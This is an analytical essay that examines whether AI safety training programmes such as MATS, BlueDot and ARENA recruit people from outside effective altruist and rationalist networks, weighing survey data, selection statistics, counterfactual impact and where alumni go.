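The trend for women is steadier, though a change in who chose to answer the question could have produced some of it. Over the four cohorts, women passed the mentors' bar, the analysis's measure of success, at about the same rate as men (7.8% compared with 8.2%). In the tenth cohort, women were 28% of those who passed. Not everyone who passes becomes a fellow, but women probably made up between a quarter and a third of the fellows who started that summer.

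### BlueDot, SPAR and AI Safety Camp

BlueDot Impact has trained about 16 people for every MATS alumnus, so any general claim about newcomers to AI safety courses is mostly about BlueDot's participants. BlueDot had 400 participants in 2022 and had trained more than 10,000 people in total by 2026. That total includes people who took its biosecurity course, and BlueDot doesn't say whether "trained" means finishing a course.

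In mid-2024, the typical participant in BlueDot's technical course was a working professional with a computing background, usually in Britain or the United States. More than half of all BlueDot participants have joined since then, and BlueDot began running courses every month in 2025. The mid-2024 description may still fit the technical course, but there is little reason to expect it to fit the others, such as the one on AGI strategy.

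SPAR's remote, part-time format lets many kinds of people take part, but it isn't evidence of who joins. Ellen's examples of newcomers to AI Safety Camp, from law, hardware design and India, are not much better evidence, because they would be accurate even if the camp had taken only one person from each.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She quotes an external assessment, commissioned by AI Safety Camp, which found that the camp "draws from people already interested in AIS" (AI safety). This suggests that few participants are new to the subject, but it doesn't show whether they became interested through an EA group, a university lecture or a newspaper.

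### What jobs, countries and gender reveal about ties

In ARENA's seventh round, the EA field-builder was the only participant whose job title showed a tie to effective altruist or rationalist networks. The three AI safety researchers probably had some ties too, given the field's origins in those networks, but people now do such research in companies and universities with no EA history. Any of the other participants could have been a longtime LessWrong reader or a newcomer who found ARENA on a job board.

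Some of the career histories in Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrate how much a list of occupations leaves out. She asked people whose work she considers high-impact how they had come to do it, and published short summaries written by an AI model. Three of them had been through MATS:

- Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, paused a doctorate in machine learning and did MATS in early 2023. Somebody had handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for safety research.
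- Kidd joined the pilot round with a background in physics. He had read LessWrong at school, helped to run the EA group at the University of Queensland and attended the first AI Safety Fundamentals course.
- Adam, a student at Harvard, had made most of his close friends through a reading group run by the university's AI safety society. He met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats and then applied to MATS.

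A cohort profile that listed degrees would describe these three people as a machine-learning student, a physicist and an undergraduate, and would not distinguish them from outsiders with the same degrees. Bergal picked people she knew of, so we can't tell from them how common such ties are among fellows.

Nationality is little better as evidence of recruitment beyond these networks. ARENA names countries without saying how many people came from each, so a cohort of 20 Britons and one Kenyan could produce the same list as one split much more evenly between the two countries. A participant from Nairobi or Manila may also have heard of a course in London through a local EA group.

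A higher share of women does not by itself show that a programme recruits beyond effective altruist and rationalist networks, because women are better represented among effective altruists than among alignment researchers. In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers, but by only about two to one among the effective altruists. A programme could therefore raise its share of women a good deal by recruiting more effective altruists and no outsiders. The recent shares of women at ARENA (34%) and among MATS's applicants (31%) are both close to the share in AE Studio's sample of effective altruists.

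The subjects a programme offers also affect its gender balance. Commenting on AE Studio's results, MATS compared the research interests of 719 applicants from two earlier rounds. Interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most heavily male, and interest in AI governance skewed most heavily female. A programme that adds governance projects will probably attract more women, even if it doesn't change where it advertises.

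The best hint that ARENA's cohorts include people from outside effective altruist and rationalist networks comes from participants' remarks. After the seventh round, some told ARENA that they had never before been in an environment where they didn't feel alone in their interest in AI safety. Regulars at EA groups or conferences would be unlikely to say that, but someone who had read LessWrong for years in a town without a meetup might well say it. ARENA doesn't report how many participants felt this way.

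### What surveys have asked so far

No published figure has been found for any of the five programmes on how many participants identified with EA or the rationalist community, or had attended their groups and events, before applying. Unpublished figures may exist. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, a commenter who appears to speak for MATS wrote that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and kept them private. AGI Safety Fundamentals and the support organisation AI Safety Support have also shared survey results with outsiders on request, for *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*.

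MATS came fairly close to measuring recruitment from outside effective altruist (EA) and rationalist networks when it asked summer 2026 applicants about their past involvement in AI safety. The answers show who was new to AI safety, but someone who took a BlueDot course after seeing an advertisement would give the same answer as someone who took it because a university EA group urged them to.

MATS has also asked mentors to rate scholars' commitment to reducing the risks from AI, and in winter 2023–24 the median scholar scored 8 out of 10. A score of 5 meant that a scholar was partly motivated by the risks but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. Critics who worry about a shared outlook may see the high median as evidence of one. But the scores don't measure ties to effective altruist or rationalist networks, because an outsider who had read the arguments on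 their own and found them alarming could score 10.

AE Studio's survey of the wider field found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so researchers who never visited either site had little chance of taking part. Even if AE Studio had asked respondents about their ties to effective altruist and rationalist networks, the resulting figure would have been much too high. It also used separate forms for alignment researchers and for effective altruists outside technical alignment, which makes the overlap hard to see. When a commenter raised this, AE Studio agreed that some overlap was unavoidable but said its main results held up when it sorted people differently.

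The survey of 329 people by Bergal's team could lead readers to underestimate how many respondents had ties to LessWrong and the EA Forum. Only 4% named LessWrong, and 3% the EA Forum, among the four biggest influences on their careers. With only four answers allowed, and some people listing "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", a person who had read LessWrong every day for years could easily have left it out.

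The EA Survey also can't show what share of a MATS or BlueDot cohort is involved in EA, because it asks people who are already involved how they became involved.

### A question that would measure prior ties

If a programme asked applicants whether they are effective altruists, the answers would be hard to interpret. Mjreard's *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify as effective altruists and now identify only as people working on AI safety. If that impression is right, a programme could recruit from the same circles every year and still report a falling share of effective altruists.

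A yes-or-no question is also bad at capturing slight ties. In a comment on Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career grantmaker at a foundation outside the movement recalls that EA and AI safety had been "vaguely on my radar for years". The grantmaker started taking them seriously after seeing a Coefficient Giving job advertisement on LinkedIn, then got in touch with a college classmate who turned out to work there, and eventually completed a BlueDot course. Such a person could honestly deny being an effective altruist despite knowing somebody at the field's largest funder.

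It would be better to ask what people had done and when, for example: "Before you first applied to any AI safety course or fellowship, had you done any of the following? Please give the year you first did each one."

- Read LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or the EA Forum at least once a month for half a year.
- Posted or commented on any of them.
- Attended an EA or rationalist group, meetup, course or conference.
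- Used 80,000 Hours' website, newsletter or job board.
- Had a careers call with 80,000 Hours.
- Worked for an EA or rationalist organisation, or received a grant from one.
- Had a close friend, partner or colleague who was active in either community.
- None of these.

A second question could be whether the applicant identified with either community at the time, with "I had not heard of it" as an answer option.

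The phrase "any AI safety course or fellowship" matters because people move between programmes and can gain ties in earlier ones. Asking at the end of a programme would be too late for the same reason. In winter 2023–24, for example, MATS held a workshop to prepare scholars for EA Global, the movement's main conference, so some may have formed their first ties to EA through MATS.

ARENA could start asking the question almost at once, because it already surveys every participant before the first day. All 29 people in the seventh round answered that survey, and the question would add a minute or two to it. One round would be too small for a reliable percentage, because each person counts for more than three percentage points. Three rounds in a year would give about 90 people.

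To find out whether admission changes the mix of insiders and outsiders, a programme would have to ask all its applicants about their ties to these networks and hide the answers from whoever selects them. Otherwise applicants would guess which answers improved their chances, and some would exaggerate their ties. Thomas-Walters suggests adding a box to application forms where people can agree to the use of their data for research, which would cover these answers too. She found that only two of the 17 programmes she audited published a response rate for the survey behind their claims about results. Any figure on ties would need a response rate, since insiders may be more willing to fill in a form for people they know.

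Reporting the answers item by item would be more useful than giving a single percentage of outsiders, because critics disagree about which ties matter. The items about 80,000 Hours are separate, so readers could decide whether to include its users.

BlueDot has the most to gain from asking applicants about their previous contact with EA, because it is large and already records how they heard of its courses. It could then compare the two answers to work out how many people who came through a LinkedIn advertisement had never been to an EA event, and whether friends who made unspecified referrals were mostly recommending the course to fellow members of EA or rationalist networks.

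## Whether recruits from outside do as well

Defenders of narrow recruitment expect people from the older networks to do better, on average, than outsiders. None of the five programmes appears to have published results broken down by participants' earlier ties to those networks. The nearest substitutes are BlueDot's results by source channel for March 2024 and MATS mentors' ratings of fellows with different kinds of referee. Both samples are small, and both rely on people inside the field to decide what counts as doing well.

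### BlueDot's results by source

Participants in BlueDot's alignment course could finish with a project, which BlueDot rated as low, moderate or high quality. A high rating required clearly written, original work that was directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. Jones also counted who dropped out and who was "highly engaged", meaning that they missed at most one session with their discussion group. He gives only some of the figures for each source:

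| Source | High-quality project | Dropped out | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 30% | not given | not given |
| 80,000 Hours | 16% | not given | not given |
| Rational Animations | some | 9% | 45% |
| Search engines | not given | 7% | not given |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole course | 12–15% | 17% | 30% |

(The range for projects in the last row is there because BlueDot's published figures for the course don't quite agree.)

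The project results support the case for narrow recruitment. LessWrong readers produced good projects at about twice the average rate, while people recruited through advertisements produced none. The discussion group facilitators also didn't pick out anyone recruited through advertisements as especially promising. But people recruited through 80,000 Hours were close to the average, so the advantage seems to be specific to LessWrong readers rather than shared across the older networks. Jones suggests that LessWrong readers are used to doing small research projects and writing them up, which is roughly what the course involved.

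The drop-out figures fit the defenders' view less well. People who found the course through a search engine were the least likely to leave, and those who came from Rational Animations' videos were more engaged than average, although BlueDot had turned away most applicants from that source. Some of these people will have had ties to the older networks, but neither route requires any, so distance from the networks can't easily explain why so many people from LinkedIn left. A simpler explanation is that someone who searches for a course wants it more than someone who clicks on a LinkedIn advertisement.

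However, very few participants came from the advertisements. If there were 12, four of them would have dropped out, compared with the two expected at the average rate. If each had a 13% chance of producing a high-quality project, the chance that none did would still be nearly one in five.

Project quality is also a doubtful measure of ability. Doctoral students produced high-quality projects 27% of the time, and postdocs and professors only 6%. Professors are presumably no worse at research than their students, so the measure must partly reflect how much time people had. Jones doesn't break the results down by both source and career stage, and the recruits from LessWrong may simply have included more doctoral students.

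The measure can miss experienced outsiders in particular. One participant who worked in national security did an interesting-sounding project at work but couldn't share it, so BlueDot couldn't fully assess it. A couple of others, including people already in senior roles, skipped the project to focus on their jobs.

People from poorer countries also did worse. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with an average income above $20,000 a person, compared with 81% of the rest. Jones lists better schooling, more free time and money, and faster internet as possible reasons. He decided not to use country in selection, partly because it seemed unfair and partly because a programme might fix some of these problems.

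### The June 2024 course

BlueDot Impact's advertising had improved a lot by June. BlueDot said it accepted LinkedIn applicants more often than those from other sources and rated more of them "strong yes". But the course was still running then, so BlueDot had no figures on who finished.

The figures BlueDot published afterwards cover the course as a whole. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 28% of participants submitted a high-quality project, up from 15% in March. Jones thinks changes to the project phase may have helped keep people coming. BlueDot had kept discussion groups together, given out templates for proposals and write-ups, set up regular check-ins and shown participants examples of good projects.

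The average participant in June did almost as well as LessWrong readers had in March. Part of the LessWrong advantage may have been knowing what a good project looks like, which anyone can learn from a template and a few examples. But the two courses are hard to compare, because BlueDot had planned to admit more doctoral students in June and also changed its judges. In March it relied on staff, facilitators and people it knew, and in June it hired judges through a public advertisement. Results by recruitment source would show whether outsiders did as well as LessWrong readers in June, but BlueDot doesn't seem to have published any for that course or later ones.

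### How well selectors predict performance

The case for preferring insiders is stronger if selectors are good at predicting who will do well. BlueDot's selectors have a poor record of this. In March 2024, 14% of participants rated "strong yes" submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others. The "strong yes" group was also slightly less likely to be highly engaged (28% compared with 30%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Based on interviews, Jones thought that the best applicants were keener but also busier, and that the two effects cancelled out.

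Facilitators agreed with the selectors to some extent. They recommended 11% of the "strong yes" participants and 5% of the others, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). Facilitators and selectors may both have recognised real promise, or both may have liked people who talked about AI safety in a familiar way.

People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its strong participants, which Jones sees as another sign that the ratings were predictive. This comparison is partly circular because he counted anyone with a "strong yes" as a strong participant whatever they did on the course, so people rated "neutral" were bound to be under-represented.

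#### Mentors' ratings at MATS

MATS mentors rate fellows on their skill in the subject, how well they carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its mission. The average of these four ratings is the main measure of performance in the MATS selection data.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with what was in the fellows' applications, such as education, experience and the result of a coding test. For the eighth and ninth cohorts it adds reviewers' scores, including one for motivation to work on AI safety. Together these features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. (The text says less than 25% in every cohort, which its own table contradicts.)

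These percentages are probably too high. A formula fitted to about 60 people will match some of their ratings by luck, and more so the more features it uses. The analysis seems to use five features for the seventh cohort and nine for the other two. If so, the standard correction (adjusted R²) lowers the figures to about zero, 23% and 12%.

In another respect, the percentages understate what selectors can do. Only people who got in have ratings, and they had all passed the same selection stages, so there were fewer differences left to predict from. An application may help identify people who would struggle badly but be of little use in predicting which of two strong candidates will do better. MATS reaches much the same conclusion and calls fine ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork". A selector therefore has little basis for predicting that an insider will do better than an outsider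 when both have similar scores near the cut-off.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the coding test predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. But its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Fellows with higher coding scores also tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Selection alone could produce this pattern, so defenders of narrow recruitment can't safely take it as a sign that strong engineers care less about the risks. If MATS admits people who either code very well or care deeply about the risks, the weaker coders who get in will mostly be people who care deeply, even if coding skill and concern about the risks are unrelated among applicants.

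These results also bear on the dispute between Habryka and Kidd about whether MATS participants have been getting worse. Kidd cited higher coding scores, but these are poor evidence of better fellows if they don't correlate with better mentor ratings. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the sixth to ninth cohorts, which is a small rise at most and doesn't support the idea of a decline. However, mentors change between cohorts, and some may judge fellows against the standard they have come to expect.

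#### Fellows with referees in AI safety

The closest thing to a comparison of insiders and outsiders at MATS is a comparison of fellows by type of referee. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in the ninth cohort, mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 to the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.31 to the other 54. Fellows with a referee from a science or engineering department outside AI averaged 7.90, but there were only nine of them. The 40 with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, half a point below everyone else.

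Once MATS had taken its reviewers' scores into account, knowing whether an applicant had a referee who worked in AI safety did not improve the prediction of fellows' ratings. The scores explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings among 59 fellows, and adding the information about referees left that figure unchanged. The reviewers had scored motivation to work on AI safety, so they may already have picked up whatever the referee's employer indicated. A programme that reads applications carefully therefore seems to have little reason to give extra credit for knowing someone in the field.

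Even the third of a point may partly reflect how MATS measures performance. Two of the four ratings are for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, which favor people from the older networks. An outsider who scored 8 for subject skill and research, and 6 for knowledge and commitment, would average 7. An insider with the opposite scores would also average 7, though the outsider would be the better researcher.

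In practice, mentors rarely give such uneven marks. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation across the four ratings, and attributed this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression influences every mark. This effect could hurt outsiders if their unfamiliarity with the field made their research look weaker than it was, or help them if their excellent research persuaded a mentor that they were committed.

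Publications are a measure of success that depends less on one mentor's impression. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but the groups had only 21 to 87 people and each formula was tested on the same people it was fitted to, so the real figures are probably lower. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the most useful feature was the reviewers' score for past publications, and a chemist with no ties to effective altruism can have many of those.

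#### First impressions

Informal judgements seem no more reliable. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a LessWrong post from early 2023, includes an exercise in which an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they first met. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time on a ten-point scale, then rated them again based on what they had done since.

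The average rating changed by only 0.05 points, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large when most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now ranked highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, so the true errors may have been larger.

Similarly, the organiser of a 2015 workshop run by CFAR, a rationalist training organisation, told LawrenceC that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. LawrenceC later worked at two of the field's research organisations. This evidence weakens the argument for recruiting through personal contacts, because a contact's opinion of a beginner may be unreliable. It doesn't show that outsiders do as well as insiders, since all 60 people in the exercise were already committed to the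 field.

### People who would have entered the field anyway

Even if insiders perform better, a programme doesn't necessarily achieve more by admitting them, because some would have entered the field without it. The relevant measure is the programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it.

In an invented example, an insider has a 60% chance of working in AI safety after a programme and a 50% chance without it, while an outsider has a 30% chance after it and a 5% chance without it.

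| | 20 insiders | 20 outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI safety after the programme | 12 | 6 |
| Would have done so anyway | 10 | 1 |
| Added by the programme | 2 | 5 |

The reported success rate would be 60% for insiders and 30% for outsiders, yet the outsiders add 2.5 times as many people to the field. Insiders would be the better choice only if each one added were worth more than 2.5 added outsiders. The result also depends on the assumption that only 5% of outsiders would have entered the field on their own. Outsiders who apply have already shown some interest, so the share could be higher, and at 20% the two groups would add the same number.

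Nobody has measured how likely participants were to reach the field without these programmes. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes she audited had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. In MATS's alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she argues that people that keen are the most likely to have reached the field anyway. In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but that figure combines very different levels of confidence. Bergal is more optimistic. She writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that past efforts have had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field, though her evidence is also largely self-reported.

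Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. This is a fair point, and it can change which cohort adds more work. If the programme brings forward by six months everyone who would have entered anyway, it gains five years of work in total from the ten insiders and half a year from the one outsider. Over the next five years, the insiders' cohort would then add 15 years of work and the outsiders' cohort 25.5. Over a single year, the figures would be 7 and 5.5. The insiders' cohort adds more only if the work has to have its effect within about 18 months, which is shorter than the "few years" until AGI that MATS's side assumed in the same discussion.

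Thomas-Walters adds a second condition, that a new recruit must be better than whoever would otherwise have taken the job. This applies to both insiders and outsiders, but not necessarily to the same degree. If thousands of people are competing for junior research posts, one more machine-learning graduate from either group adds little. Experienced managers are harder to replace, and the field seems to be short of them.

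The best objection to this is that averages may not matter much. A commenter who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, guessed that the top three participants in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, a programme should look for exceptional people and worry less about the rest. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Her answer is more convincing for a gifted student who already knows the field well than for an equally gifted one who has never heard of it. Recruiters who stay within the older networks will find only the first student, though the second would gain far more from being recruited.

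## Where alumni go and whom they work with

People can stay in AI safety without staying in effective altruist or rationalist networks. An alumna might test models for a government institute, work mostly with civil servants and computer scientists, and stop reading LessWrong. Another might leave the field for a job at a bank and still attend rationalist meetups regularly. Alumni surveys mostly measure whether people still work on AI safety. The charge of insularity depends more on who pays them, who recommends them and whom they work with, and much less is known about that.

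### How the programmes connect people

ARENA counts integration with the existing AI safety community as one of its measures of success. It pursues this mainly by basing participants for four or five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office they share with researchers, start-ups and other training programmes. ARENA reports that the 29 participants in its seventh round, in early 2026, rated being based there 9.9 out of 10 on average. They liked talking to researchers over lunch and meeting people by chance. For the first time, ARENA also housed everyone in one block near the office, so they spent their evenings together too. Asked what they had gained most, 14 people mentioned machine-learning skills and 12 mentioned personal connections.

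Some of these connections were to organisations outside effective altruism. Of the eight guest speakers during the taught weeks, four worked at Google DeepMind and one at Meta. But at least three of the eight, including some of those from the two companies, had been through ARENA or MATS, and another had founded ARENA.

The 80,000 Hours job board listing *MATS Research* describes the fellowship as a way to connect people with the Berkeley AI safety research community. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Through MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the listed types of connection. Fellow scholars were a major source of value for 82% of respondents, and 72% said the same of their mentors.

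Some respondents described a change in their whole social world. One felt "much more 'in the alignment world'" than they would have been otherwise, and thought that being in the community made them more likely to direct big life decisions toward AI safety. Another called MATS the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences", which are Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, so this person was hardly new to rationalist circles. A third said the experience was slightly negative and made them feel they had no place in the community. People like that may leave the field, and a survey of alumni careers would show that they left but not why.

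MATS's 2025 survey had 123 respondents. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although skills were the most common answer. The conclusion is defensible if connections and references are combined, which gives 45 mentions, but some people may have named both. Respondents also chose to take part, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

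References may do more to connect people to the field than the survey suggests. An outsider who completes one fellowship often leaves with a referee at an AI safety organisation, and applicants with such a referee were roughly twice as likely to make a MATS stream's list in summer 2026. Having that referee may help her get a second fellowship and put new outsiders who don't have one at a greater disadvantage.

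#### The extension in 2024

The links were tightest for scholars who wanted to stay on after the main programme. MATS offered a four-month extension in 2024, and MATS set three conditions for joining it:

- The scholar's mentor had to endorse them.
- The scholar had to find outside funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.
- The research plan had to satisfy reviewers, who were selected MATS alumni and other contractors.

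Of 50 applicants, 36 met the conditions. About 45% of them worked from LISA, 11% from FAR Labs (a shared office in Berkeley) and the rest remotely. A scholar whom a mentor disliked, or whose ideas the two funders found unpromising, would have struggled to continue, even if the scholar would have impressed a university department. The mentors, funders and reviewers all belonged to much the same circle, though the reviewers' judgements may have been sound.

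This dependence on grants may have weakened. In the 2025 survey, 18 of the 20 respondents from the fourth and fifth cohorts had received funding since MATS, compared with 16 of the 63 from the seventh and eighth. But earlier alumni had more time to apply, and the survey analysis counts a blank answer as no funding.

#### Where alumni publish

Among the alumni surveyed in 2024, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45%). Posts are quick to write and get comments from people who know the subject. But their readers are mostly people the critics would call insiders, so a researcher who publishes only there may never hear from a specialist in another field who could point out that the method has been known for years.

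The later figures suggest more contact with outsiders. About a third of the 106 people in the 2025 analysis, or roughly half of those who had published anything, had a paper at a leading conference. For the 2024 extension scholars, the retrospective gives a figure of 57% with a paper accepted, but describes it once as a share of everyone and once as a share of those who published. If the second description is right, 43% of all the scholars had a paper accepted. Conference reviewers are usually strangers to the author, so these papers are some evidence of contact beyond the forums. They don't show whether the co-authors also came from outside.

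### Moving between programmes

Some alumni go on to another fellowship rather than a job. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, the research centre GovAI and the policy institute IAPS. It found that 21.5% of them had done another fellowship: 12.4% beforehand and 11.1% afterwards, with some doing both.

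Most MATS fellows who do more than one fellowship do MATS later. Of the 218 MATS fellows in the dataset, 15.1% had done another fellowship first and 6.9% did one afterwards. The order is usually reversed for ERA, another research fellowship, where 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% did one after. Clay also counted 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Governance programmes are more closely connected. There were 13 moves between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and the Talos Network (which concentrates on placing people in jobs), although GovAI has only about half as many fellows in the data as MATS.

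Clay was surprised that so few people had done a fellowship before, and took this as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence. That is true only in a narrow sense, because a fellow on his first programme may have run an EA group for three years, and the dataset doesn't record that.

The true number of repeat fellows is probably higher. Clay points out that people are less likely to list a junior programme on LinkedIn than a prestigious one, so someone who did SPAR and then MATS may list only MATS. His count also leaves out people who repeat the same programme. A commenter on his post found that on average 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

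The same commenter compared repeat fellowships to undergraduates' internships at several companies, which seems fair. Somebody changing careers may need six months of supervised work instead of three, and each programme brings a new supervisor. It would be more worrying if people kept doing fellowships because only fellowships would pay them. Another commenter wondered how many come back mainly for the money. In 2024, one extension scholar was considering whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option.

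Some alumni return as mentors or employers. MATS lists Apollo Research both among the start-ups its alumni have founded and among the organisations that supply its mentors. Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder, gave a careers talk to ARENA's seventh round. Alumni return in similar ways in good apprenticeships and in fields that are closed to outsiders.

### How many stay in AI safety

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents worked on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share among all those surveyed would be about 36%. That is an extreme assumption, but people who have left have less reason to reply.

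MATS later said, when it opened applications for its ninth cohort, that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded an organisation in the area. It gave roughly the same figures in its call for summer 2026 applications. After the 2024 survey, MATS had said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, usually from public information, so the 80% figure may be based on more complete data than the survey.

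Clay also arrived at about 80% across his nine fellowships. He calls this "directional" because he used AI tools to extract the data, worked quickly and decided case by case what counted as AI safety. He estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. A commenter noted that MATS claimed 446 alumni when Clay had found 218, and suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and stopped mentioning MATS. Others may have become senior enough to leave it off their profiles.

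#### BlueDot's class of 2022

BlueDot has the best before-and-after comparison of the same people. It offered places to 342 people on its 2022 alignment course, which its founders ran while working at EA Cambridge, a local EA organisation. From the applications, BlueDot estimated that 18 people (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for all 342 online and sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety more or less full-time (36%, though BlueDot reports 37%).

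BlueDot looked for everyone, so people who ignored the survey still counted in the total. But its staff decided whose work was motivated by AI safety, and they were judging the results of their own course.

The increase of 105 people includes 85 who had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot believes that it helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot thinks that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course therefore redirected at most 6% of those admitted.

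BlueDot recorded people's career plans rather than their ties, so the 20 weren't necessarily outsiders. They would include any effective altruist who had planned to work on malaria but switched to AI safety. Conversely, the 85 could include a programmer who had become worried about AI on her own and knew nobody in the field.

Participants in 2022 may well have formed ties on the course itself. BlueDot was short of discussion group leaders and filled gaps by messaging its own contacts at the last minute, so a participant who knew nobody at BlueDot had a good chance of joining weekly discussions led by someone the organisers knew. BlueDot has since recruited paid teaching fellows, each of whom leads several groups.

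The 36% figure is also a poor guide to later courses. Of the more than 7,000 people reached by 2025, nearly 1,000, or about 14%, were in full-time AI safety jobs, though many of the 7,000 had only just finished and the group had taken a wider range of courses. BlueDot also advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters's audit found no definition of such a role, no denominator and no method for the claim.

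#### The other three programmes

Unusually, AI Safety Camp paid a consultancy, Arb Research, for an outside assessment. The assessment found that participants were already interested in AI safety. If so, the camp's successes are probably more like BlueDot's 85 than its 20. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested that the camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to do the same. Having an outside assessment is therefore weak evidence that the camp did better or worse than the others.

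The clearest evidence of what people do after SPAR is in Clay's dataset, which contains 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS and five between SPAR and Apart, another research programme. SPAR has been taking hundreds of people a year, so these moves can account for only a small part of its alumni.

On the last day, ARENA asks participants about their plans. At the end of the seventh round, four people were in hiring processes for technical safety roles, one of them as a direct result of the programme, and about 25 more were applying or intended to apply. Participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them had risen only from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, because it was already high when they arrived. Plans that people make in the final week, among enthusiastic colleagues, may not last.

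### Who employs them

The published figures on employers are patchy, and they say almost nothing about government.

| Alumni | What is known about their work |
|---|---|
| MATS rounds from 2021 to 2023 (72 replies) | 35 in alignment jobs or internships, 21 independent researchers, 1 on AI capabilities |
| MATS extension, five months later (18 people) | 6 independent researchers, 4 doctoral students, 1 at a technical safety organisation, 1 building skills in other industry, 3 without work |
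| MATS alumni, as of the ninth call | More than 200 spread over AI companies, non-profits, a think tank and a government institute, with no breakdown |
| Clay's nine fellowships (647 profiles) | Mostly non-profits among those in AI safety; about 30 people at leading AI companies outside their safety teams |
| BlueDot's 2022 course (342 people) | 123 in AI safety, with no breakdown by employer |

(The first row converts percentages into people. The second leaves out three people whose work the retrospective doesn't set out clearly.)

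The employers named for the 200 alumni are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo. The list looks varied, since RAND, an American think tank, is decades older than either EA or LessWrong, and the UK institute answers to ministers. But MATS has not published how many alumni work at each, so critics and defenders could both cite the list. For example, 190 of the 200 could work at the companies and safety non-profits, and only ten at RAND and the UK institute.

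Independent researchers are the hardest group to classify. They have no employer to give them colleagues from other backgrounds, and in 2024 many of them lived on grants from funders close to EA. They may depend on effective altruist and rationalist networks for income more than other alumni do. They can also be very isolated. One respondent to the 2024 survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and credited the connections made at MATS with keeping them committed to an AI safety career.

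Doctoral students seem to be better evidence that alumni move beyond effective altruist and rationalist networks, since universities have their own budgets and standards. One MATS alumnus took an idea from the fellowship back to a doctorate at Imperial College London. Another had got more people at their university interested in alignment, and an adviser there was about to offer a course on safety. Such moves may bring outside scrutiny into the field, but only if the academics also influence the student.

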